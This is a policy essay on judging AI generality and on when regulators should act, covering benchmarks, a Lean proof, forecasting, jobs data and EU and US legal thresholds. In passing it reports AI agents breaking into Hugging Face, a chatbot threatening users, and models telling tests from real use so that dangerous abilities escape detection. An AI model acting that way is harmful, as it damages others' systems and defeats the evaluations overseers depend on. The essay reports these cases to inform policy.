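The foundation's competition shows that a system doesn't have to be general to do well on the benchmark. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with a score of 72.56%. Entrants build their systems for the benchmark and must be able to run them offline. The winning entry scored about as well as GPT-6.2 Astra did on the standard setup, though the comparison is rough because the contest uses a separate set of private games.

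The score is evidence of general capability only because the same model also does well at other things. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on tests of scientific research workflows, building interactive 3D scenes and planning for robots, and second to Fable 5.2 on factual knowledge. Tabarrok's *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (2026) reports that the model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, got 98% of the final answers right on 50 unpublished, research-level problems in theoretical physics, at less than $3 a problem. Each problem would take a world expert up to about a day.

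Those physics problems were new problems in a familiar field, which makes them a weaker test of general capability than a new kind of task. There is less evidence on new kinds of tasks. Some models score about the same on static grid puzzles but very differently on tasks that require exploration. In ARC Prize's table, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small score 83.9% and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, which uses static puzzles, but 72.44% and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, which requires exploration. The setups may account for some of that 28-fold difference, but probably not all of it.

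A model can also solve a puzzle without keeping what it learned. *PotARCin* (2026) examines whether models that solve an ARC puzzle can then reuse the rule in closely related cases, as someone who understood it could. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) was impressed that GPT-6 Astra built symbolic descriptions of each game, but thought the key question was how robust that ability is. He expected it to have plenty of trouble with open-ended work.

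Early reactions to GPT-6.2 Astra support his view. Mowshowitz finds it extremely good at hard problems but strikingly bad at working out what the user wanted. ARC-AGI-3 also requires the model to discover the goal, but that goal is fixed, and the game confirms when the model has reached it. By contrast, a client who asks for a "short" report may not know what she wants until she sees a draft.

### Three standards for general intelligence

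The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI declared the AGI era because GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on a test built by ARC Prize. ARC Prize declined to call the model AGI because the test's games are small and closed, unlike the real world. The disagreement is partly about what "AGI" means.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It draws on a widely used theory of human mental abilities to divide cognition into ten parts, including knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, vision, speed and the storage of long-term memories. Each part is worth 10%. The paper scores GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%.

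This standard is useful because it shows where a model falls short. The total score is less useful, because strength in one part can hide a complete absence in another. A system with full marks on nine parts and nothing for storing memories would score 90%, yet it would remember nothing from one day to the next. Another limitation is that the theory describes how abilities vary among people, and machines' abilities may not divide up the same way.

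Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, uses a lower bar that he calls "Minimal AGI", an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive task people can typically do. The agent need not be exceptional, but a single ordinary task that it can't do counts against it. A team of sceptics could test a system by spending several months looking for such a task. Today they would find one sooner, given the trouble GPT-6.2 Astra has with users' intentions. Digg reported in November 2026 that Legg gave a provisional 65% chance of reaching Minimal AGI before 2028.

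Demis Hassabis, another co-founder, uses a much stricter definition that requires the full range of human cognitive abilities. The Free Press Journal reported in October that he had proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and testing whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915.

That test excludes memorised answers almost completely, and it requires a system to find a new way of describing the world rather than solve a problem someone has already stated. The result would also be easy to check, because astronomers already knew that Mercury's orbit turned slightly faster than Newton's theory predicted. But failure would be hard to interpret, because nearly every human would fail too. Far less text survives from before 1911 than current models train on, so a system might also fail for lack of training data. And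 one success in physics would not show that the system could do unrelated tasks, such as running a meeting.

A model could meet any one of these standards and fail the others. It might rediscover relativity but fail at an ordinary errand, and so fall short of Legg's standard, or it might meet Legg's standard without ever having an original idea. None of the three standards measures danger, so a law that took effect at "AGI" would need to specify which standard applied and why it was relevant to the harm in question.

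### The Riemann hypothesis as a hard case

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, and a 76,000-line version followed within the week.

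Several of the usual doubts about test scores do not apply here. Claude cannot have memorised the answer, since nobody had found one in 167 years. A careless marker cannot have missed an error, because Lean accepts only valid steps. The proof also shows that an AI system can contribute to very long reasoning at a level beyond what mathematicians had managed, which no benchmark with known answers could show.

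Success at mathematics in Lean shows much less about breadth, because the task is close to ideal for checking. Without a checker, a system that averaged one mistake per million lines would have about a one in 24 million chance of writing 17 million correct lines. Lean flags each mistake as it happens, so the same system can correct it and carry on. Few kinds of work come with such a checker. Nothing automatically flags an error on the second page of a business plan, and everything after that page may depend on it.

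Alpöge also did part of the work, guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Mowshowitz quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Bernhard Riemann posed the question, and generations of mathematicians had agreed that it was worth answering. The proof is therefore weak evidence about whether Claude can choose a research problem, which was the doubtful step in the argument about AI research. We also can't tell from one success how often such attempts fail.

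People who conclude from a feat like this that machines can do everything are making what Marcus calls the fallacy of composition, assuming that what is true of a part is true of the whole. In *OpenAI's amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*, he had already found this mistake in reactions to another model. A regulator who dismissed the proof as "only mathematics" would be equally mistaken, because it is the clearest evidence so far that AI can exceed the best human performance in a field, and other fields, including breaking into computers, also give quick, reliable feedback.

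### Forecasting

Forecasting contests have an advantage over most tests because nobody knows the answers at the start. No program can check a forecast until the event happens. The questions also cover politics, economics, science and sport, so a good forecaster needs wide knowledge and must judge how much weight to give each piece of it.

AI systems took the first two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026, AFP reported in October. The contest is open to people and machines, and no AI system had won it before. The result is impressive, but the winner in a large field has usually had some luck as well as skill.

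In a second comparison, Metaculus pooled forecasts, which reduces the role of luck. It set a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August 2026. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. A year before the spring round, they had led by 20 points.

This is some of the best evidence that recent gains extend beyond coding and mathematics. It doesn't yet contradict Narayanan and Kapoor, who predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events. The gap was already about this small in the spring, so the bots caught up quickly and then stayed level for at least one season. We would expect this if the best human forecasters are already close to the limit of what anyone can foresee. If the bots pull clearly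 ahead in 2027, the prediction will have been wrong.

Forecasting also leaves out action. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of a strike doesn't have to negotiate with the union.

### Jobs

If AI could do a wide range of work reliably, employers would eventually need fewer people for some of it. It makes sense to look for this first among young workers, because firms can stop hiring beginners long before they dismiss experienced staff. Three studies from 2026 examined young workers and reached different results.

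In *No Widespread Displacement* (August 2026), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford report that US employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. They began the research in 2025 with records from the payroll company ADP. They rank occupations by how much of the work AI could do and follow employment by age. In the first version, they also compared workers within the same firm, so a bad year for particular employers could not explain the gap.

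The 19% gap compares employment in the exposed jobs with employment among the peers, so it is not the share of exposed jobs that disappeared. The gap would be 19% if employment fell from 100 to 95 in the exposed jobs while it grew from 100 to 117 among the peers. Comparing workers within a firm also doesn't rule out some other explanations. A technology company that hired too many junior programmers during the pandemic would cut back on programmers and not on receptionists, with or without AI. Higher interest rates and work sent abroad could affect the same occupations.

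The Banque de France's October study, *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people*, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, but found no discernible fall in total headcount. The two results are compatible, since in a firm that replaces 10% of its staff each year and gives a quarter of those jobs to young people, a 20% cut in young hires lowers headcount by only 0.5%. The timing does not by itself show that AI caused the drop in hiring, because many exposed industries were coming down from a hiring boom at the same time.

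Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, Head Topics reported in November. Youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, as it would in a generally weak market for young workers. Such a market could also obscure a modest effect of AI, since the finding counts much more strongly against a large effect than a small one.

On balance, AI may be making it harder for young people to enter some occupations, but it has not yet caused widespread job losses. A drop in entry-level hiring would be only indirect evidence about capability. An employer may stop hiring because an agent already does the work, or because the employer expects that it will by next year. To tell these apart, researchers would need records of which AI tools firms use. They could then compare similar teams that got the same tool at different times.

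### Why effects cannot serve as a warning

AI's effects lag behind its abilities, as electricity's did, because people have to reorganise their work first. AI has already spread fast compared with earlier technologies, and Bengio and colleagues put weekly use of the leading systems at 700 million people or more by early 2026. But using a chatbot requires much less change than reorganising a department around it.

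Measurement adds to the delay. If a firm takes a year to change its hiring and researchers take six months to collect and analyse the data, a published effect reflects the models of 18 months earlier. METR's latest estimate is that time horizons double every 3.6 months, so they would have doubled five times in those 18 months. A regulator who waited for employment figures would be responding to systems with about a thirtieth of the current time horizon.

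Economic effects may be the best evidence of breadth. Unlike a benchmark designer, an employer who hands work to AI suffers the consequences of its mistakes. If AI took over much of the work in accounting, teaching, logistics and law at once, it would be hard to argue that it had only learned to pass tests. A change in one occupation would be much weaker evidence, since a system that could only translate could still put translators out of work.

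Neither case would show that AI was dangerous. A model widely used to fill in insurance forms could transform office work without helping anyone attack a power station. An employment survey also wouldn't detect criminals' use of AI to break into networks.

### Work without supervision

Giving AI systems real work and recording what happens provides evidence sooner than employment data does, and this evidence is harder to fake than a test score.

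The simplest test is whether a paying client would accept the work. Fable 5 completed 15.8% of the freelance projects on the Remote Labor Index, so some of its work was good enough to buy. At Epoch AI, no model met the standard expected of a permanent employee on any task. Both results cover single pieces of work, but an employee also has to keep working when nobody has divided the job into tasks.

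METR's time horizons are the closest measure of general capability, but they do not extend far. A Planned Obsolescence post by a METR researcher in early 2026 shows how hard they are to predict. In January the researcher had guessed that horizons would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. A new model appeared within weeks, and the researcher raised the guess to more than 100 hours. In November METR's highest figure was 27 hours.

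The post also questions whether longer horizons would mean much. Nobody can usefully split a one-hour debugging job among several people, but a project that takes months almost always consists of smaller jobs. If agents could reliably do two-week tasks, some could manage the others and assign them parts, and the team might keep a project of any size moving. But dividing a six-month project well enough for workers who never see the whole might itself take two months.

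Current agents are not close to completing a 160-hour project without help. An agent with a 50% time horizon of 27 hours and a constant risk of fatal mistakes would succeed less than 2% of the time. More convincing evidence would come from leaving agents in charge of a real function, such as a company's customer refunds, for several months. The company would record each time a person had to step in and how serious the problem was. If people had to step in less often even as the work became more varied, that would be hard to explain except by growing general capability.

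Incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face provide evidence that nobody planned to collect. This evidence excludes whatever agents manage to hide, and it comes only after something has gone wrong.

| Evidence | What it would show | What it would leave open | Observed by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on unfamiliar tasks | The model can learn or reason without a memorised answer | Whether it copes when goals are vague and feedback is slow | Yes, in closed games and unpublished physics problems |
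| A major discovery | Ability beyond the best people in one field | Breadth, and how much people contributed | Yes, in mathematics |
| Forecasts as good as experts' | Broad knowledge and sound weighing of evidence | Whether the model can act on what it predicts | Yes, level with professionals but not clearly ahead |
| Work accepted by employers | Quality that someone will pay for | Whether the model can do a whole job | In part: 15.8% of freelance projects in one test, no task at Epoch |
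| Sustained independent operation | Planning and recovery from mistakes over weeks or months | Whether anyone would use it for harm | In part: software tasks of about a day, half the time |
| Measured uplift | How much the model adds to what people can do | Effects on other tasks and on more skilled users | In part: a 1.8-fold speed-up on one research task, no clear gain for beginners completing laboratory work |
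| Large economic effects | Breadth and reliability, if many occupations change at once | Danger, and what the newest models can do | No: mixed signs of less hiring of young people |
| Real incidents | Harmful ability or behaviour outside a test | How common it is, and what went undetected | Yes, including the Hugging Face break-in and AI-assisted cyberattacks |

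## How much evidence should regulators wait for?

In December 2026 a regulator has strong evidence that AI can break into a test network, some evidence that it speeds up AI research, and very little evidence of large effects on the economy. Acting now could burden companies and their users needlessly, but waiting for more evidence could mean acting after the damage is done. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma. They say it may get harder because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go undetected before release.

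How much evidence a regulator needs depends on the action it is considering. The four levels of concern, from monitoring to a pause, impose very different burdens, and simple arithmetic shows how much the evidence needed for each can differ.

### When a measure is worth its cost

Suppose a harm of size H will happen with probability p if nobody acts, and a measure costing C would avert a share e of it. The expected benefit is p × e × H, so the measure is worth taking when

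p > C / (eH)

In the following invented example, the harm is 100 and every measure would avert 30% of it.

| Measure | Cost | Probability of harm needed |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure rule | 0.1 | 0.3% |
| Testing duty | 1 | 3.3% |
| Pause in development | 30 | Never worth it |

The pause would sacrifice 100 to prevent a harm of 100, so it breaks even only if the harm is otherwise certain. If the harm were 1,000, the pause would be worth it at any probability above 10%.

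Assuming that all three measures are equally effective overstates the benefit of the disclosure rule, since publishing a safety plan does not itself stop an attack. If disclosure averted only 1% of the harm, it would require a probability of 10%, three times what the testing duty requires. The case for disclosure therefore depends heavily on what regulators learn from it.

A narrow gain affects the decision by changing p. Suppose a regulator starts at 2%. A coding gain that is a third more likely if the danger is real than if it isn't raises p to 2.6%, which is still too low to justify the testing duty. A result three times as likely if the danger is real, perhaps a break-in at a hardened network, raises p from 2% to 5.8%, which is enough for the testing duty but far too low for a pause. On the table's numbers, the disclosure rule was already worth adopting at 2%, before either result.

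### What waiting can buy

The formula only compares adopting the testing duty now with never adopting it, but a regulator can also wait, learn more and then decide. If the probability of harm is 5%, adopting the duty now has a net benefit of 0.05 × 30 − 1 = 0.5. Suppose the regulator could find out for certain whether the danger is real by waiting a year, and that no harm would happen in the meantime. The regulator would then adopt the duty only if it was needed, and the net benefit would be 0.05 × (30 − 1) = 1.45, almost three times as much.

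That advantage shrinks if the harm is irreversible and some of it happens during the year. Waiting is still better only if the duty could still avert at least 11 of the original 30 units of harm. If it could avert only 5, waiting would be worth 0.2, less than acting at once. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so a regulator has less time to learn about such a model than about one its developer can switch off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June.

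The regulator might also learn very little during the year. If companies don't disclose incidents and models behave well in tests, the regulator might discover a real danger only 30% of the time. Waiting would then be worth about 0.44, slightly less than adopting the testing duty now.

A disclosure rule could improve those odds. Suppose it costs 0.1, averts no harm by itself, and raises the chance of discovering a real danger to 80%. Adopting disclosure now, and the testing duty later if regulators discover a real danger, is worth 0.05 × 0.8 × 29 − 0.1 = 1.06, about twice as much as either alternative. But if the delay halved the harm the duty could avert, the value would fall to 0.46, and requiring tests immediately would be slightly better.

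Rules can be hard to reverse as well. If the testing duty cost 1 a year and legislators kept it for ten years regardless of the evidence, its total cost would be 10 and it would need a probability of 33% to be justified. Legislators can reduce this problem by making a rule expire unless they renew it.

### Rules that generate evidence

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, faced this choice in September 2024, when he vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers assess, before releasing a model, whether it could cause or enable critical harm. He also asked three experts to lead a report on what the state should do instead. In the resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) took no position on any particular bill but recommended rules that generate evidence, including public disclosure, access for outside evaluators, protection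 for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harmful incidents.

They also argue that policymakers can count simulations, models, adversarial tests and historical comparisons as evidence, as well as harm that has already happened, just as nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do enormous damage. By that standard, the UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks count as evidence. The nuclear comparison makes prediction look easier than it is, though. Physicists can calculate the effects of a blast, but nobody has a comparable theory for predicting from a test score how much damage criminals would do.

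The report's historical cases give a better reason not to wait for evidence to appear by itself. Tobacco companies suppressed independent research, and the energy industry had internal documents on the risks of climate change, so anyone waiting for public proof was partly waiting for companies that had reasons to withhold it. Bommasani and colleagues do not accuse AI companies of the same motives. But a company with a good reason for secrecy can still leave the public poorly informed, as Anthropic did when it redacted most of METR's best evidence on how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating.

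*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) treats the lack of evidence as a reason to regulate. It distinguishes substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which limit how they do it. For food, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Poor scientific understanding can be a good reason to postpone the ban and still be a reason to require the label.

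Their paper lists 15 process rules, such as registering advanced models, reporting incidents, commissioning independent risk assessments and documenting how to shut a system down. By their count, in February 2025 the United States had only one of them in place, a government institute for AI safety. State laws have since added several others.

Casper and colleagues think companies will not produce enough of this information voluntarily. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users, and the company never published a report on what went wrong. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down the dangers of their products, because an opponent could use the documents in court. Without a duty to investigate and keep records, a developer can be better off not knowing about the dangers of its own product.

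Regulators may not learn much from a long run without accidents either. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart during its tenth launch in 1986. Nine successes in a row are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 28%.

The paper's best-known argument is that demands for more evidence can help delay regulation. Casper and colleagues print three statements with the subject removed and invite readers to guess their sources, which are a doctor's 1965 testimony about tobacco, a 1990 paper against climate action, and a 2024 letter about AI by members of Congress. The resemblance is uncomfortable but proves little, because the two older cases were chosen with hindsight. People have surely said the same about products that turned out to be safe. The argument about incentives is stronger, since companies that would benefit from delay also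 control much of the evidence.

Casper and colleagues call the downside of registering too many models practically negligible. That is fair for a registration form, but an independent risk assessment takes far more work. They reply to concerns about this burden that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already publicly committed to the most burdensome practices. That reply works for large companies but not for a start-up without a compliance department, which is one reason to exempt small developers.

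### The case against acting yet

Opponents of SB 1047 wanted evidence of harm before lawmakers imposed new duties. Newsom wrote in his veto message that California's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress told him there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would lead to mass casualties, and feared unintended consequences for American competitiveness. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that governments should depart from existing regulation only "once we understand the marginal risks" of AI relative to existing computer systems.

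Casado's standard is reasonable, because breaking into computers is already illegal and a new law should add something. But these statements all date from 2024, before an AI model had broken into a hardened network in a test and before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The claim that the risks are hypothetical is now much weaker for cyber security. It is easier to defend for the risk of beginners making biological weapons, since the laboratory trial found no clear evidence that AI helped beginners complete the work.

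Some opponents have a financial interest in the outcome. Casper and colleagues complain that a prominent article calling for evidence-based AI policy did not disclose that five of its seventeen authors had ties to companies. A later note acknowledged that some affiliations were missing but did not list them. Such ties are a reason to examine the argument more carefully, but they do not make it wrong.

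Other opponents were more concerned about the limits of government power. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that many scholars who opposed SB 1047 thought the state was exceeding its legitimate authority. On this view, a liberal government should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This is a strong objection to requiring a licence to build a model, but a much weaker one to requiring accident reports.

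Opponents also have a point that a testing duty may delay a useful product, and nobody records the benefits people miss as a result. If these losses raised the duty's cost in the table from 1 to 5, the duty would need a probability of 17% instead of 3.3%.

### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of calculation. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules of the game. For an AI catastrophe there are no similar past events and no precise model, so forecasters rely on personal judgment, and their estimates can differ by orders of magnitude. The consequences of a policy are also uncertain, including whether it would help or do harm.

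This is a good reason not to put one forecaster's probability into the formula and adopt whatever policy comes out. But regulators can still use the formula to find which disagreements matter. If serious estimates range from 1% to 20%, all of them are above the 0.3% needed to justify the disclosure rule, so the regulator does not have to decide who is right. The same estimates fall on both sides of the 3.3% needed to justify the testing duty, so the disagreement matters for that decision.

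Uncertainty about whether a policy would help is harder to deal with. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose nonproliferation, their term for limiting how many people can obtain powerful AI. They argue that it would make many products depend on the same few models, so one flaw could affect them all, and would keep useful tools from defenders. If they are right, e is negative, and nonproliferation is a mistake however likely the harm is. Better capability tests would not settle this dispute, which is about what restrictions do.

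They would rather invest in resilience, which means preparing so that a shock does less damage. Their proposals include protecting democratic institutions, building technical expertise in government, developing early warning systems and helping defenders adopt AI. They also want to promote competition and open models, although they admit that this could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

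Narayanan and Kapoor, Casper and colleagues, and Bommasani and colleagues all support transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. They disagree about much else, so these measures look like a sensible place to start.

Regulators who rely on resilience still need to act early, because a hospital cannot replace its old computers in the week after a dangerous model appears. Governments also need to know which defences to strengthen, and a test of one specific skill may be more useful for that than a general index. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves called for urgent action in September 2026 after progress in cyber security surprised them.

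### Should rules target the model or its use?

Wang and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose model is the right thing to regulate. The same model may write children's stories, screen job applicants and check software for errors, and each use raises different problems. These uses share little except the model's technical properties, such as its size. Rules based on those properties are "broad in scope, but shallow in substance", because they apply to many systems but rarely address the particular harm that worries people.

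They recommend regulating uses and consequences instead, and looking at the whole risk chain, which is the sequence of steps from an intention to a harm. For a biological attack, someone starts with an idea, turns it into data such as a genome, makes a live organism from the data, then grows, tests and releases it. Regulators should ask what currently makes each step difficult, which laws rely on that difficulty, and whether AI reduces it.

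The answer can differ from one safeguard to the next. A model that gives better written instructions may do little to weaken a law that works by controlling access to dangerous materials. But if a journal protects the public by leaving details out of published methods, a model that can work out those details defeats the precaution. For regulators, a narrow gain therefore matters most when it removes an obstacle that an existing safeguard depends on.

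Rules about technology can also encourage people to work around them. Wang and colleagues describe how European legislation on genetically modified crops covered those made with recombinant DNA, a method of combining genetic material in the laboratory. Seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations, which may be at least as risky. An AI developer could similarly respond to a limit on training compute by finding a method that uses less.

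Even so, Wang and colleagues accept technical triggers as a last resort. They require that rules about uses be impractical for the risk in question, that the harm be severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and that the benefits of a technical trigger outweigh its drawbacks.

Offensive cyber skill seems to meet most of this test. A ban on hacking does little to deter an attacker in a country that will not prosecute, and the results on simulated networks make serious harm plausible. It is less clear that a rule's benefits would outweigh its drawbacks, since defenders need the same skill. A rule that gave vetted defenders access would meet that condition more easily than one that denied it to everyone. In biology, Wang and colleagues see a possible case for technical rules because the harm could be catastrophic, but there is weaker evidence that current models would help a beginner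 carry out an attack.

### What triggers the law now

Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model must display "significant generality" and be able to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model usually qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (the basic calculations a computer performs) and it can generate language, images or video. A smaller model can also qualify, and a model above that threshold can be excluded if it lacks generality.

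Stricter duties apply to a general-purpose model with "systemic risk". Article 51, reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, puts a model in this category if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Commission takes to mean abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the figure for general-purpose status. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

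A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, and may argue that its model does not belong in the category. If the Commission disagrees, the developer must test the model, including by attacking it, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes that the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand access to a model and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

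The EU's July amendment to the Act, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), left both tests unchanged. The computing threshold was already becoming outdated. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably exceed it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update despite requests from experts and governments. A Commission spokesperson told Out-Law, a legal news service, that the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown how to reach frontier capabilities with less computing power. The threshold can therefore include models that are no longer among the best and miss some that are.

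Designation could correct the second mistake because it lets the Commission look at what a model can do. But Bertuzzi (2026) reported in February, in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, that the Commission had given low priority to rules on the criteria for designation. The Commission can still designate a model, but developers have less idea of what would lead it to do so.

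The Act is also ambiguous about what benchmarks should measure. A recital in *CHAPTER V*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of this part of the Act, calls for thresholds and benchmarks that are "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. A hacking test might predict risk well but generality badly, and the recital does not specify which should count for more.

The July amendment did add one rule that does not depend on how general a system is. It prohibits companies from selling AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban applies if this is the system's purpose, or if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. It covers small, specialised image generators and large general-purpose ones alike. Wang and colleagues had suggested filters against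 such images as an example of a justified technical rule, because the harm was already well documented.

American state laws rely more on the size of the developer. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Its definition of these models also includes "generality of output". The law places the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish a safety framework.

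New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same revenue figure. It will require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

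Revenue is a better guide to whether a company can afford an audit than to how dangerous its models are, since a company of twenty people could release an excellent hacking tool. Casper and colleagues defend thresholds based on cost and computing power for process rules, because a badly drawn threshold mostly means unnecessary paperwork for a few companies. The same mistake would be much more serious if the threshold determined which models a government banned. Bommasani and colleagues want legislators to be able to change the threshold's value and also replace the measure itself when it stops working.

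California's law takes narrow gains into account, but indirectly. Large developers have to publish a framework that includes the thresholds they use to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and the state can fine a company that breaks its own framework. Legislators decided which companies the law covers, but largely let those companies decide how much hacking or biological skill is too much.

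### Acting on expected progress

Capability thresholds can apply to a single field, like OpenAI's "Critical" level for cyber security. Anthropic has one for AI research, which is met if AI has sped up the company's progress enough or if the company expects it to. On 10 November 2026, in an amended filing for its planned sale of shares, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this "on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

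Anthropic thus treated a forecast as enough to cross its threshold, which is one way to deal with the evidence dilemma. If a developer needs six months to build new safeguards, and the time horizons of AI models keep doubling every 3.6 months, those horizons will be about three times as long by the time the safeguards are ready. A developer that started only after observing the danger would spend those six months with safeguards designed for weaker models.

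Outsiders cannot easily check a forecast, particularly when much of the data behind it is secret. Anthropic also wrote the threshold and decided for itself that it had reached it. Companies can face legal liability for misleading investors in such a filing, which is some reason to take the statement seriously. But rapid progress can attract investors, so reporting it is not necessarily against the company's interests.

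Regulators could make such forecasts easier to trust by collecting them before the model is ready. A developer might have to predict its next model's scores on several tests, give the predictions to an outside evaluator, and later explain any large errors. A developer that repeatedly underestimated its progress would have to act at a lower threshold.

### Which triggers respond to a narrow gain?

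| Trigger | What activates it | Effect of a gain in one field |
|---|---|---|
| "Significant generality" in the AI Act | Ability to do a wide range of tasks | None, if the system remains specialised |
| The AI Act's computing threshold | More than 10^25 operations in training | None, unless the gain took more training compute |
| Designation by the Commission | Capabilities or impact equal to those of the most advanced models | Possible for a general-purpose model, at the Commission's discretion |
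| State laws | Training compute and the developer's revenue | Does not change who is covered, but may cross a company's published threshold |
| The EU's ban on non-consensual intimate images | A system's purpose, or foreseeable results without adequate safeguards | Direct, for specialised and general-purpose systems |
| Company capability thresholds | Observed or expected ability in a particular field | Direct, but the company makes the judgment |

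Most of the legal triggers are based on generality or on size, which regulators use as a rough substitute for generality. That makes sense for deciding which developers to monitor, because broad models are the most likely to acquire abilities that nobody planned, and a government cannot closely follow every small AI company.

These triggers are less suitable for deciding when a developer needs stronger safeguards. If a large general-purpose model suddenly becomes much better at hacking, its legal category stays the same. The developer may have to revise its risk assessment, but whether the safeguards improve depends on how well the developer does that and how closely the regulator checks. A trigger based on cyber skill would respond directly to the change, whether or not the model could also plan research or design a chart.

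The largest gap is for dangerous specialised systems from small developers. A program built only to find and exploit software flaws could fall outside the EU's general-purpose rules because it is not general enough, and outside the state laws because its developer is too small. Legislators could close the gap by requiring further testing of any system that passes a specified cyber test. To keep the burden low, they could start with a short automatic test for systems sold for security work and require a full evaluation only of those that do well.
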